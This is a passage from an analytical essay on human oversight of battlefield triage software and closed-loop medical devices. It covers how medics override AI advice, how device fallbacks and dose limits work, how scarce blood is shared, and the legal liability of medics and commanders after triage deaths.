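A drone complicates this, because it is meant to help before the medic has reached anyone. The medic needs its information to choose whom to approach first. Designers could split the advice into two stages. On the way, the screen would show where the casualties are and suggest an order for visiting them. When the medic reached a casualty, it would hide the severity rating until the medic had finished a quick examination and entered a category.

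The medic also needs to see the evidence behind a rating. ATRACT's software counts crawling, like running, as an uninjured action. But a soldier with two broken legs might crawl towards cover, and a screen that showed only "uninjured" would hide the medic's reason to doubt the rating. Showing "crawling, not examined" would be much safer and almost as short.

Filling gaps in the data can make this problem worse. *A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of robots on 20 simulated casualties, with nine findings to report for each. The robots' sensors alone produced 55 of the 180 possible answers, and 25 were right. The team added a program that infers missing findings from the others, using probabilities set with the help of three emergency-medicine experts. It produced 171 answers, of which 96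 were right.

Accuracy among the answers given rose from 46% to 56%, but the number of wrong answers rose from 30 to 75. For severe bleeding, the program was right for 12 of 19 casualties. These guesses may help a robot decide where to look next. But a medic's screen should show an inferred "no severe bleeding" differently from an observed one, for instance as an outline instead of a solid symbol.

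Explanations are only useful if the medic has time to read them. Ahmad and colleagues made heat maps showing which parts of an image influenced their software, and found that the background had partly influenced how it classified an arm injury. Engineers can use such maps to find faults, but a medic under fire would get more from a plain label such as "video only, no pulse reading".

### If nobody responds

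A program needs a rule for when the medic does not respond. If its ranking takes effect after a countdown, a medic with both hands in a wound will appear to agree with it, and *d* will fall towards zero however skilled the medic is. If nothing happens until the medic confirms, a bleeding casualty's evacuation request could be delayed until the medic is free to tap the screen.

A better default is to let the last human decision stand and to allow the program to raise an alert but not reorder the queue. If nobody has examined a person, the program could send the evacuation team that person's position and the words "not examined", so that rescuers know the person exists.

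Medics should be able to reject advice as easily as they accept it, for example with one large button for each that works with gloves on. A button that accepts the whole list would make accepting easier than rejecting, because a medic could accept the advice on fifteen casualties with one tap but would need several taps to reject it for three.

Making advice harder to reject reduces error only if it prevents more mistaken overrides than correct ones. Some designers might prefer this approach because medics sometimes override correct advice. But a tedious confirmation box may deter good overrides as much as bad ones, since a tired medic may give up in either case. In the first example, if the box cut *d* from 0.5 to 0.3 and *f* from 0.05 to 0.03, the final error would rise from 9.5% to 9.7%.

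### Who may overrule whom

More than one person may want to change a ranking. The following division of authority would fit the law and what each person can know.

| Person | May change | Should not change |
|---|---|---|
| Medic beside the casualty | The casualty's category and treatment | Anyone's place because of side or rank |
| Senior clinician | The order across several sites, on medical grounds | A medic's finding without new medical information |
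| Evacuation crew | The loading order, for medical or safety reasons | The casualty's recorded category |
| Commander | Whether and when a rescue goes ahead | The medical order of the casualties |

When a medic and a senior clinician disagree about a finding, the medic's examination should normally prevail, because the medic can feel a rigid abdomen that no camera shows. The clinician usually has more training and may know how much blood and surgical time is left, and so is better placed to judge how to share two surgical teams among twenty casualties.

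Commanders have legitimate reasons to stop a rescue. If a helicopter cannot land near the most urgent casualty, the commander may send it elsewhere, and the medic then has to rank the casualties it can reach. The log should record the diversion as a tactical decision. If it were recorded as a change of medical priority, a later reader could not tell whether the reason was a dangerous landing site or an order to put prisoners last.

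Lee and colleagues also warn that an enemy could imitate a commander's or medic's voice and send false orders to the drone. They propose authenticating every instruction and building in "non-overridable casualty priority rules". Taken literally, those rules would conflict with the medic's final say. The two can coexist if the fixed rules prevent remote instructions from making the program do certain things, such as rank people by which side they are on, but leave the medic free to reject its assessment of a particular patient.

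### When the patient changes or the link fails

A medic's override should stand until somebody re-examines the casualty. It cannot be permanent, because casualties get better and worse. But if a program that receives new readings every minute, like the Polish evacuation system, discarded the override each time, the medic would have to keep making the same correction. If the casualty's pulse rises sharply while an override is in place, the program can flag the casualty for re-examination and show what has changed since the medic's decision.

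ATRACT's chest sensors had a radio range of about 300 yards in the cadet trial, and the project relies on a base station to combine the data. Jamming, terrain or a damaged drone could cut the link. If that happens, the medic's device should keep the last ranking and show its age in large figures, because a 20-minute-old triage category may be worthless for someone with internal bleeding. The medic also needs a way to sort everyone by hand, on paper or offline.

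When the link is restored, the base station and the medic may hold different lists. The device should compare when somebody last examined each casualty, not when the record arrived. Otherwise, an old reading that uploads late could replace the findings of a more recent examination.

Medics can consult remote specialists only while they have a working communications link. The British Army's *Blood drop zone* describes an exercise in Canada in which paratroopers' medics made video calls to specialists thousands of miles away for advice on treating the wounded. The same unit could be cut off behind enemy lines. If medics needed a specialist's approval to override the software, an enemy could stop them from doing so by jamming the call.

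### Should medics have to give a reason?

Written reasons for overrides can reveal a fault in the program that no medic would notice alone. If medics in ten units keep moving children up the list, the program probably underestimates children's risk. The record also protects the medic, because a note made at the time, such as "pulse normal, abdomen rigid", is better evidence than a memory months later. It also protects patients from a medic who uses overrides to favour comrades, because an auditor could check whether overrides move the force's own soldiers up more often than equally wounded prisoners.

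Entering a reason for each override takes time. If it takes 20 seconds, a medic who disagrees about two casualties loses 40 seconds, perhaps while a third is bleeding. A hurried medic may also choose whichever reason comes first in a menu, which would give auditors misleading data.

A rule that applies only to disagreement makes agreement easier and creates a record of medics who reject advice but not of those who follow it. A medic who expects superiors to search that record after a death has a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation.

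There is a strong case for recording overrides, but not for making the medic stop to write the record. An override should take effect at once, while the device logs the case automatically. The medic could add a tap or a few spoken words, then complete the note after the casualties have gone. The force should also ask for reasons in a random sample of cases where the medic agreed. It cannot estimate *d* without reviewing those cases, because it would not find the wrong recommendations that medics accepted.

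### What a real right to override requires

A reject button is of little use to a medic who lacks time, information, competence or protection from punishment. In *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, Zhou and Greipl (2024) say that users should have enough time to question a system's output and a second source to check it against. Without these, a person may become a "human rubber stamp". The paper is about the use of force, but both conditions also apply to triage.

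For a medic, the second source of information may be a pulse taken by hand, a comrade's report or the raw video. Competence means being able to judge both the patient and the program, including which patients the program handles badly. Protection from punishment means that reviewers treat an honest, reasonable override that turns out badly no more harshly than an honest, reasonable decision to follow the program.

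The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024) covers part of this question. It says that where AI gives an operator "advice", teams should identify alternative sources of information. They must also analyse how functions are divided between people and AI, so that humans remain in control and accountable. Training must include difficult cases that force users back to manual methods, and organisations must ensure that people of any rank feel safe discussing problems with an AI system.

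That last duty is valuable but limited, because someone who is free to raise a concern in a meeting may still not be free to reject a ranking in front of a commander. The policy's chapter on human–AI teams also sets no minimum time for a user to think. Its cover note calls the policy in many ways an "ideal end state", because many supporting tools were still in development.

The best-known American policy on human judgment is a directive on weapons. According to The Cove, it requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Triage software does not use force, so the Pentagon's general AI principles are more relevant. One of them, "governable", provides for switching off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but a medic more often needs to reject one ranking and keep using the rest.

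How closely American projects follow these principles is also uncertain. The January 2026 AI strategy puts speed first and, according to Defense One (2026), treats "responsible AI" as one of the "blockers" to remove. In October 2026, the congressional watchdog, GAO, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* that the office in charge of responsible AI faced problems with staffing and collaboration. Officials acknowledged that projects do not always follow the guidelines closely (Eisner, 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*).

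Usability standards are more practical. The medical-device standard IEC 62366-1 requires manufacturers to identify how users could make dangerous mistakes and to test the design with representative users. For ATRACT, Lee and colleagues cite two general standards, ISO 9241-210 on human-centred design and the Common Industry Format for reporting usability tests. They suggest measurable thresholds for triage time, accuracy for different wounds and operator workload.

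A buyer should add *d* and *f* to these, measured with hurried medics and deliberately wrong recommendations. Estimating a *d* of about 50% to within ten percentage points takes roughly 100 planted errors. If only one recommendation in ten is wrong, so that medics don't become unusually suspicious, the test needs about 1,000 decisions, such as 25 from each of 40 medics. Checking whether medics catch errors that disadvantage prisoners as often as errors that disadvantage their own soldiers would double that number. This is a large exercise for an army medical service, but the service can run it in simulation before using the system on real casualties.

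## What can a medic still override when a machine gives the treatment?

A medic can reject a program's advice before it affects the patient. A closed-loop system adjusts the treatment itself, so the medic can change its target, limit it or switch it off, but can't remove fluid it has already given. If nobody responds, a closed-loop system continues the treatment, while a sensibly designed advisory system leaves the last human decision in place.

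Armies want these machines because a bleeding casualty's drip needs constant small adjustments. In a US Army study, *In vivo evaluation of an adaptive resuscitation controller*, Snider, Vega and colleagues (2024) expect medics in future wars to look after casualties for up to 72 hours before evacuation. A medic with several casualties can't spend that time adjusting one person's drip.

### How the loop works, and how a misplaced sensor breaks it

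In a blood-pressure loop, a sensor measures the pressure in an artery. Software called a controller compares the reading with a target that a person has set and calculates how fast to infuse fluid. A pump delivers the fluid, the patient's pressure changes, and the sensor takes a new reading. A ventilator loop works similarly, for instance by measuring blood oxygen and adjusting the oxygen in the gas the patient breathes.

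The Army controller tracks how much a given volume of fluid raises this patient's blood pressure. It runs the pump fast enough to raise the pressure by about 6 mmHg (millimetres of mercury) a minute until the pressure reaches the target. It gets a new reading every 15 seconds, so it can change the flow 480 times in two hours, far too often for a medic to approve each change.

Suppose a casualty's average arterial pressure is on target at 65 mmHg, and 100 ml of fluid raises it by 5 mmHg. The sensor on an arterial line must be level with the heart. The crew lowers the stretcher but leaves the sensor clipped to a pole, 20 cm too high, so it reads about 15 mmHg too low.

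1. The controller receives a reading of 50 and calculates a shortfall of 15.
2. The pump infuses 120 ml a minute.
3. After two and a half minutes and 300 ml, the screen shows 65 and the pump slows down. The real pressure is 80.
4. The extra pressure dislodges a clot and the casualty bleeds again. The pressure falls, and the pump speeds up.

The screen showed the patient's blood pressure on target just before the new bleeding began. *Monitoring Inputs, Control Architectures, and Failure Modes in Closed-Loop Vasopressor Systems* (Felippe, Dias and colleagues, 2026) lists this kind of levelling error among the faults of arterial lines, which are otherwise the most dependable sensors for these systems.

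Losing the signal altogether could be worse if the software treated a missing reading as a pressure of zero, because the pump would keep giving fluid without the reading ever rising to the target. One controller in *In Vivo Evaluation of Two Hemorrhagic Shock Resuscitation Controllers* (Rodgers, Berard and colleagues, 2024) had a maximum rate of 250 ml a minute, which would deliver a litre in four minutes.

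### Results in pigs and patients

Snider and colleagues used 15 anaesthetised pigs. Three died during the first bleed, before the controller had started, probably because of a catheter problem. The controller gave the other 12 their own blood back and then a salt solution. It reached the target blood pressure in about two minutes on average and kept the pressure within 5 mmHg of the target for 78% of the time. When the pressure was outside that range, it was usually too high.

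The researchers then bled the pigs again and let the controller use only salt solution. It kept them within range 88% of the time, but infused an average of 52 ml a minute, or about 6 litres in two hours for a 40 kg animal. One pig's heart failed during rapid infusion. The controller had no rule for a patient who stops responding to fluid and would have kept infusing, so the staff lowered the target for two pigs whose venous pressure had risen too far. A medic could also lower the target, but would probably not have the central venous catheter that the staff used to tell when this was necessary.

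A medic is also unlikely to have an arterial line. Rodgers and colleagues therefore gave two controllers only one reading a minute, as a pressure cuff might, and tested each on five pigs. The controllers stayed within range for 83% and 91% of the time, but the readings still came from an arterial line. The team also put real cuffs on the tails of nine of the pigs. These gave a reading only 72% of the time and were within 10 mmHg of the true pressure only 55% of the time. They did worst at low pressures, when a bleeding patient most needs a correct reading. A cuff on a human arm may do better, but the experiment shows only that the controllers can manage with infrequent, accurate readings.

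Some casualties also need vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure by tightening the blood vessels. In *Closed-loop automated critical care as proof-of-concept study for resuscitation*, a system that could give both fluid and vasopressors kept five pigs within range for 77% of 255 minutes. The Army team is at an earlier stage with these drugs. Lopez, Marrero Bermudez and colleagues (2026) tested ten controller configurations on a bench simulator in *Comparison of Controller Logics for Automating Vasopressor Administration*.

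Few of these experiments compared the machine with a person. *Performance of closed-loop resuscitation of haemorrhagic shock* did so in rats. *Closed-loop oxygen control improves oxygen therapy in acute hypoxemic respiratory failure patients* and *Automated closed–loop FiO2 titration* did so in hospital patients. Felippe and colleagues describe a comparison during heart surgery.

| Patients | What the machine adjusted | Time on target, machine | Time on target, staff |
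|---|---|---|---|
| Rats in shock from bleeding | Fluid | 65% and 81% (two algorithms) | 77% |
| Rats in shock from bleeding | Fluid and a vasopressor | 74% | 60% |
| Adults on high-flow oxygen | Oxygen | 96.5% | 89% |
| Children on ventilators | Oxygen | 96% | 78% |
| Adults in heart surgery | Four heart and blood-pressure drugs | 79% | 66% |

The machines matched the staff on time on target with the rats and did better with the human patients, but time on target does not measure survival. In the adult oxygen study, dangerous drops below 88% were not significantly rarer with the machine. *Physiology-guided personalized mechanical ventilation to prevent ventilator-induced lung injury* cites a review of 51 randomised trials in which automated ventilation reduced staff workload and matched experts at adjusting settings, but it calls the benefit to patients uncertain.

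There is much less evidence on how often people have to step in. Staff had to interrupt one early cuff-based system in 7 of 60 patients because of monitoring failures, mostly caused by shivering. Felippe and colleagues found that studies often describe overrides and takeover times in words instead of measuring them. An army therefore can't work out from this research how many machines one medic could safely supervise.

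### Why taking over is hard

A controller that works well can hide that a patient is getting worse. Suppose a casualty's blood pressure stays at 65 for an hour while the pump's flow rises from 30 to 90 ml a minute. A medic adjusting the drip by hand would notice each increase and suspect bleeding. With the controller running, the pressure looks normal and the pressure alarm stays silent. The medic may learn of the bleeding only when the bag is empty, and then has to take over a much sicker patient.

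The FDA's *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023) warns of this problem and recommends that devices display how much treatment they have given, with alarms where necessary. It also warns that users may check a reliable machine less often and lose the skill to do the job themselves.

The first minutes after a medic takes over from the machine are risky because drugs take time to act. A change in the flow of norepinephrine, a common vasopressor, takes three to five minutes to affect blood pressure, according to Felippe and colleagues. A medic who takes over while the pressure is low might double the dose just as the machine's last increase starts to work. Switching the pump off would also be dangerous, because the pressure could collapse once the drug wore off.

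Several machines may also need help at once, since a jolting vehicle can disturb every sensor on board. If each takeover lasts *t* minutes, and each machine can keep its patient safe for *T* minutes after a fault, one medic can rescue at most *T*/*t* patients whose machines fail together. With a safe period of six minutes and takeovers of two minutes, the limit is three patients. If an exhausted medic needs four minutes for each takeover, the limit falls to one. A force should use takeover times measured with tired medics to set its limit on patients per medic, and lower that limit for patients on drugs that wear off quickly.

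### Limits, fallback and a way to stop

The FDA's non-binding guidance recommends that manufacturers follow the matching international standard, 60601-1-10 from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC, 2020). The standard covers how developers should handle usability, alarms, data logs and disturbances such as a sudden change in the patient. It also cautions that classical software validation methods can be insufficient for these controllers.

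Dose limits reduce the harm from errors that nobody has noticed. The FDA suggests limiting the dose rate, the total dose and how fast the rate can change, and accounting for treatment the body has not yet responded to. In the misplaced-sensor example, stopping at 200 ml until someone checked the patient would have ended the rise at 75 mmHg instead of 80. The same limit would hold back fluid from a casualty who really was bleeding, so the medic must be able to raise it quickly after checking the pulse and the sensor.

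A **fallback state** is the mode the device enters when it detects a fault. In the FDA's example, a sensor comes off, and the device alerts the user and keeps giving the drug at a preset rate. Choosing that rate is difficult because keeping the latest rate could prolong an error if a false reading had just made the pump speed up, while stopping could be fatal for a patient on a vasopressor.

The safe state also depends on the treatment. *Automated pneumatic tourniquet for hemorrhage control evaluated using an adaptive testing platform* notes that tourniquets left on too long in Ukraine have led to amputations. If an automated tourniquet lost power, staying tight would protect the casualty's life at growing risk to the limb. Surgical robots would need a different fallback. Under human supervision, the two-armed robot in *Supervised Autonomous Bimanual Suction and Cauterization for Bleeding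 Control* (Fan, Eagleson and colleagues, 2026) sealed an average of 83% of the bleeding surface in seven injuries to spleens outside the body. After a fault, such a robot should lift its burning tip at once, but could keep suctioning so that a surgeon could see the wound.

Fallback helps only if the device detects the fault, and a false reading of 50 mmHg can look real. Felippe and colleagues recommend checking whether readings change implausibly fast. That check might catch a 15 mmHg drop within the second that the stretcher moves, but not a sensor that drifts slowly. More complex software isn't always safer. Felippe and colleagues also describe a system that adjusted drug delivery to the trend in blood pressure and was less accurate than its simpler predecessor, probably because it reacted to noise in the signal.

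Alarms should differ by urgency. A light can signal "check the sensor soon", but "pump at maximum, pressure still falling" needs a sound that the medic can hear over an engine. The medic also needs a physical switch to manual mode that doesn't interrupt the treatment, and a physical clamp that closes the line even if the screen is dead.

A handover summary should appear as soon as the medic takes over. For its contents, the FDA lists the drug given so far, the history of vital signs, the reason for the switch and how to fix the fault. When the medic turns automatic control back on, the device should prompt them to enter any drugs they gave by hand, or its dose limits will be wrong.

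Manufacturers may want to list the medic as the safeguard against every remaining fault. The FDA says that if the instructions rely on the user to notice danger and step in, tests with users should show that this safeguard is adequate. In a convincing test of a battlefield device, each medic would have several patients and face unexpected faults.

### When machines share blood or oxygen

Rodgers and colleagues allowed each pig at most one litre of whole blood, after which an operator switched the pump to salt solution. Snider and colleagues switched after ten minutes at the target pressure, to simulate a shortage. In an aid station, these experimental settings would ration blood.

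Suppose an aid station has three litres of blood, and its first casualty is bleeding inside the abdomen. Without a cap, a pump running at 250 ml a minute uses two and a half litres in ten minutes. Two more casualties then arrive who need a litre each, but only half a litre is left. With a one-litre cap, both could have had enough, though the first casualty might have died for lack of blood. If nobody else arrives, the cap withholds two litres from a dying patient for no benefit.

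Without a cap, the blood goes to whoever is connected first and bleeds fastest. A force that collects its own wounded first would give them most of the blood, even if every pump worked correctly and had no record of which side its patient was on.

Automation can also make supplies last longer. In the study of children on ventilators, the median oxygen concentration was 31.4% under automated control and 36.5% under manual control. Because air already contains 21% oxygen, the machine would use about a third less added oxygen at the same gas flow.

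Some of that saving could come from giving too little oxygen to patients with dark skin, for whom pulse oximeters tend to read too high. *Automated control of inspired oxygen*, a randomised trial in ventilated trauma and surgery patients, aimed for readings of 92% to 96%. Sjoding and colleagues found that oximeters reading in that range missed low blood oxygen more often in Black patients than in white patients. A controller relying on a falsely normal reading would leave the oxygen unchanged or turn it down, and would record those minutes as time on target. A medic using the same oximeter could be misled too, but might notice that the patient was struggling to breathe.

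The technical guidance gives little help with sharing supplies between patients. The FDA discusses several control loops acting on the same patient, and it defines an integrated set of devices as a system for the care of a single patient. The IEC standard excludes controllers whose feedback doesn't come from a patient, such as one that maintains the pressure in a shared oxygen line. Two pumps treating different patients could therefore each pass every test and still both need the last bag of blood.

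A person has to authorise each patient's share of the blood. The senior clinician should set the shares and the reserve on medical grounds, without regard to side. The manufacturer is a poor choice for this because it can't know the stock or the number of wounded. The medic beside the casualty should be free to use the patient's share, lower the target or stop the pump. Exceeding the share leaves less blood for others, so the medic should need the senior clinician's agreement. If the link is down, the medic should follow a rule settled in advance, such as releasing the reserve when no other casualty is expected.

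The pump should warn the medic well before the patient's share of blood runs out. The log should also show who set the cap and when the patient reached it. Otherwise, a casualty who died because blood was being saved for others would look like one who had not responded to treatment.

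## When can a medic or commander be punished for a triage death?

After a triage death, a medic may have to answer to a professional body, a military disciplinary hearing or a criminal court. Professional bodies decide whether someone is fit to keep treating patients. Military discipline punishes breaches of duty, while criminal law covers unlawful killing and war crimes. The proceedings are separate, so a medic acquitted in court can still lose the right to practise.

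| Proceedings | Who decides | Fault required | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional, US | State licensing board, or the military hospital that grants permission to practise there | Unsafe or unprofessional practice | From restrictions to loss of licence |
| Professional, Britain | A tribunal for doctors, other regulators for nurses and paramedics | Impaired fitness to practise | From conditions to removal from the register |
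| Disciplinary, US | Commander or court-martial | Negligence | Up to 3 months' confinement, or 18 months and a bad-conduct discharge if someone died |
| Disciplinary, Britain | Commanding officer or Court Martial | Negligence | Up to 2 years' imprisonment |
| Homicide, US | Court-martial | Simple negligence for negligent homicide, culpable negligence for involuntary manslaughter | Up to 3 years for the first and 10 for the second |
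| Homicide, Britain | Court Martial or civilian court | Gross negligence for manslaughter | Up to life imprisonment |
| War crimes | Military or civilian court, occasionally the International Criminal Court | Wilful conduct | Up to life imprisonment, and in American law possibly death |

### Negligence in American and British military law

The American offence of dereliction of duty is the easiest to prove. According to the Department of Defense's *Punitive Articles*, part of the manual for courts-martial, the duty can come from a treaty, an order or a standard procedure, so the Geneva rule on the order of treatment could create such a duty. The accused must have known of the duty or had good reason to. If neglect led to a death, prosecutors don't have to show that the accused intended the death. Willful dereliction that causes a death carries up to two years' confinement. In *United States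 v. Blanks* (2018), the highest American military court (C.A.A.F.) confirmed that negligence is enough for the basic offence. Similarly, *Neglect of duty and misconduct*, a section of Britain's Armed Forces Act 2006, makes it an offence for anyone subject to service law to perform any duty negligently.

American military law also treats some careless deaths as homicide. Negligent homicide requires only a lack of reasonable care, and Bilecki Law Group, a defence firm, gives its maximum sentence as three years. In *United States v. Kick*, a soldier argued that killing another soldier through simple negligence could not be a crime, because some civilian courts required more than that. The court upheld the conviction. Involuntary manslaughter requires worse negligence, and Jordan UCMJ Law's *Article 119 Manslaughter* gives a ten-year maximum when the victim is an adult. British manslaughter by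 gross negligence requires a serious and obvious risk of death, and conduct bad enough for a jury to consider it criminal.

Dereliction has an exception for honest incompetence. The American manual gives the example of a recruit who tries hard in rifle training but still fails to qualify. A soldier who has had an hour's training on a triage app and misreads it in good faith is in much the same position. That soldier probably has no professional licence, so the professional bodies could not discipline them.

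Medical regulators can discipline doctors, including for conduct in war. In 2012, a British tribunal struck off Derek Keilloh, although no criminal court had convicted him. He had been an army doctor in Basra in 2003, when British soldiers beat the Iraqi detainee Baha Mousa to death. The tribunal found that Keilloh had known of Mousa's injuries, had failed to protect other detainees and had been dishonest about what he saw.

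### The Billig case and the problem of proof

In 1986, a court-martial convicted Donal Billig, the chief heart surgeon at the US Navy's hospital in Bethesda, of 18 counts of dereliction of duty, two of involuntary manslaughter and one of negligent homicide. It sentenced him to four years. Two years later, in *United States v. Billig*, the U.S. Navy-Marine Corps Court of Military Review set aside every finding of guilt.

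The alleged derelictions concerned operations that Billig had performed without a supervising surgeon, although he was formally required to have one. Senior doctors had agreed informally that he could do "routine" operations alone, but they disagreed about who decided what was routine. The hospital's commanders also approved a daily schedule showing who would be in the operating room. The court was not convinced that Billig had breached any duty.

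The court also found too little evidence to hold Billig guilty of the deaths. It said prosecutors had forgotten that bypass surgery is "inherently risky", according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988). Billig had already served two years, and the newspaper reported that he doubted any hospital or insurer would accept him again.

The Billig case involved peacetime surgery, but it is relevant to oversight of triage software. A manual might tell medics to check every ranking while their commander approves a routine that leaves no time for checking. If a patient then died, prosecutors would struggle to show that a medic who followed the routine had neglected a clear duty. But the Billig ruling depended on the evidence, so it gives medics no general immunity.

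Homicide charges also require proof that the decision caused the death, which is difficult in triage. For example, a casualty might have a 50% chance of survival if treated now and a 10% chance if treated in an hour. Out of 100 such casualties who wait, 90 die, and prompt treatment would have saved 40 of them. So even after a serious error, there is only a 44% chance that any one of the dead would have lived with prompt treatment.

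That falls far short of proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *R v Broughton* (2020), a civilian case, the English Court of Appeal quashed a manslaughter conviction even though an expert had put the victim's chance of survival with prompt help at 90%. A prosecutor could argue instead that the delay hastened an unavoidable death, but would then have to prove that the patient would otherwise have lived longer. The basic offence of dereliction doesn't require a death, so a prosecutor wouldn't have to prove that the delay caused or hastened one.

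### Why an honest mistake is not a war crime

The U.S. Air Force lists prosecution for grave breaches among the possible consequences of violating the Geneva Conventions. Grave breaches are the most serious violations, and states must prosecute suspects or hand them over to a state that will. Treating someone in the wrong order violates Article 12 but is not automatically a grave breach. The First Convention's list of grave breaches includes wilful killing and wilfully causing great suffering or serious injury, and a medic who honestly misjudges a wound has not committed either of these.

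Article 11 of Protocol I adds an offence that fits triage more closely. A wilful act or omission is a grave breach if it is unjustified and seriously endangers the health of someone in the power of a side other than their own, even if that person survives. The article protects a prisoner at an aid station, but not a medic's own comrades. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary, "wilful" includes recklessness, where a person foresees a harmful result and accepts the risk, but not ordinary negligence.

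Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that established the International Criminal Court, a person must generally mean to cause the result or be aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". The court's judges have read the awareness test as requiring virtual certainty, which excludes most recklessness. Some lawyers argue that the word "wilful" in the definitions of particular war crimes sets a lower standard.

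For a medic who follows a ranking that puts prisoners too low, and so seriously endangers one of them, the two treaties lead to these results:

| What the medic knew | Grave breach under Article 11? | War crime under the Rome Statute? |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably believed that the ranking was fair | No | No |
| Should have noticed the bias but did not | No | No |
| Suspected the bias and accepted the risk | Probably | Probably not |
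| Knew of the bias and that a prisoner would die because of it | Yes | Probably, if the prisoner died |

The medic in the second row could still face discipline or a homicide charge. Britain is a party to both treaties and the United States to neither, so an American court would rely on the 1949 Conventions and its own criminal law. The International Criminal Court is unlikely to try a lone medic because it concentrates on the most serious crimes and takes cases only when national authorities fail to act.

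### Four decisions about one helicopter seat

Suppose a medic has two casualties and one seat on a helicopter. A soldier has a leg wound, but a tourniquet has stopped the bleeding. A prisoner has a small hole in his abdomen and is bleeding internally, so he should go first. The triage program may or may not rank the prisoner first, and the medic may accept or reject its advice.

A fair tribunal would judge any triage decision by what a careful medic with the same training would have done with the information available at the time. *Surgery is Thinking*, a 2026 article on surgeons and AI, likewise says that reliance on AI has to be reasonable, whether or not the decision proves correct.

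**Following wrong advice** is negligent if the medic had good reason to doubt it. If the program puts the soldier first, following its advice is hard to defend when the medic has already felt the prisoner's rigid abdomen, or had learned in training that the program performs poorly for people without sensors. A medic who had no such warning and no time for an examination has made an honest mistake.

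A medic who follows correct advice from a triage algorithm is rarely charged, even if the patient later loses a leg. But a medic who accepts every ranking without reading it could still be guilty of dereliction of duty when all the rankings are correct, because the basic American offence does not require harm. In practice, superiors would probably learn of the habit only after a death.

**Overriding correct advice** looks worst in hindsight. Suppose the program puts the prisoner first, but the medic sees what seems to be fresh blood below the soldier's tourniquet and sends the soldier instead. The blood turns out to be old, and the prisoner dies.

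Suppose the program is right nine times in ten, and this sign is 20 times as likely when the program is wrong as when it is right. The odds that the program is right then fall from 9:1 to 9:20, a probability of 31%. Overriding it is the better decision, although about three in ten such overrides will be mistakes. A tribunal that punished medics for those mistakes would be punishing good decisions. This reasoning doesn't protect a medic who invented the sign to get a comrade out first, because that would be adverse distinction.

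**Overriding wrong advice** should protect the medic, who has sent the right person. But the medic could be charged with disobedience if a commander had ordered the unit to follow the program, and if the soldier deteriorates, his family could complain. The override log would then be the medic's best defence.

### How mock jurors treat doctors who reject AI

Experiments suggest that people judge doctors more harshly for rejecting correct AI advice. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a study in which more than 1,300 people judged hypothetical lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in the brain. Just over 56% of participants sided with the patient when the case mentioned no AI, 50% when the AI had also missed the bleeding, and nearly 75% when the AI had found it.

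When the radiologist and the AI had both missed the bleeding, a third of participants sided with the patient if they were told how often the AI's "all clear" results were wrong, compared with half if they were not. A medic's lawyer would therefore want the program's error rate for similar casualties in evidence, but that rate may not be available if the casualty was a prisoner.

How a doctor uses the AI also matters. In a second experiment with 282 people, the radiologist again wrongly rejected a correct AI warning. According to Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, nearly 75% of participants found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan only after the warning, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after. If the groups were equal in size, the true gap is probably between 11 and 33 percentage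 points. Recording their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice might therefore also protect medics from some blame.

*How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability* (Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues, 2026) tested doctors as well as the public. Participants read about a cancer patient who was harmed after her doctor accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation of a standard or non-standard dose. They rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that a reasonably careful doctor could have made the same decision.

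| The doctor's decision | US public | German public | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard dose | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Rejected standard dose | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Accepted non-standard dose | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard dose | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |

All three groups judged doctors most harshly for rejecting an AI's recommendation of a standard dose. When the AI recommended an unusual dose, whether the doctor accepted or rejected it made no meaningful difference to their judgments. The American results match those in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). The German doctors are the closest of these groups to a professional tribunal, since German courts rely heavily on medical experts. They were more lenient overall than the public.

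The differences are modest, and every average is above the midpoint of 4. None of the experiments used court-martial members, a criminal standard of proof or a patient under fire. Tacconelli and colleagues used an invented case partly because there were too few real negligence cases involving medical AI to study. Still, if superiors reacted like these participants, medics would have one more reason to follow doubtful advice.

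### What combat excuses

The American manual measures negligence against a reasonably prudent person "under the same or similar circumstances". For a medic, those circumstances include darkness, gunfire, exhaustion and the other casualties. A medic who skipped a one-minute examination because two other people were bleeding might not be negligent, even though a civilian paramedic who skipped it might be.

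Combat conditions can explain why a medic missed a clinical sign or had no time to check the algorithm's ranking, but they can't excuse a medic who examined a prisoner and then left him untreated because he was a prisoner.

Better software could also raise the standard. *Surgery is Thinking* suggests that mistakes once thought reasonable may become unreasonable if a surgeon could have used AI to avoid them. Similarly, if every unit carried a reliable triage program, ignoring it might count as neglect. This argument applies only to casualties for whom the program is known to be accurate.

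### Commanders' own decisions

A commander can be at fault for decisions taken long before a casualty arrives.

Ordering medics to **use an untested system** is not automatically an offence, since the alternative may be no medical help at all. It becomes negligent if a careful commander would have asked for test results or limited the system to the patients it suited. *Meaningful human command* (2023), a study of autonomous weapons, argues that commanders can be responsible for decisions only if they are reasonably aware of how reliable their sensors and communications are. It proposes testing this awareness in simulations. A medical exercise could do the same by switching off some casualties' sensors and checking whether the commander notices who has disappeared from the screen.

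The clearest case for punishment is **setting an unlawful priority**. A commander who has the software put prisoners last, knowing that some will die for lack of care, has acted wilfully. The commander can be liable even though the medics following the ranking are innocent. Under Article 25 of the Rome Statute, a person can commit a crime through someone who is not criminally responsible, and American military law has a similar rule for anyone who causes another to do a criminal act. If the setting instead favours soldiers who can return to duty over badly wounded comrades, Article 11 of Protocol I does not apply, and the more likely charge would be dereliction or homicide.

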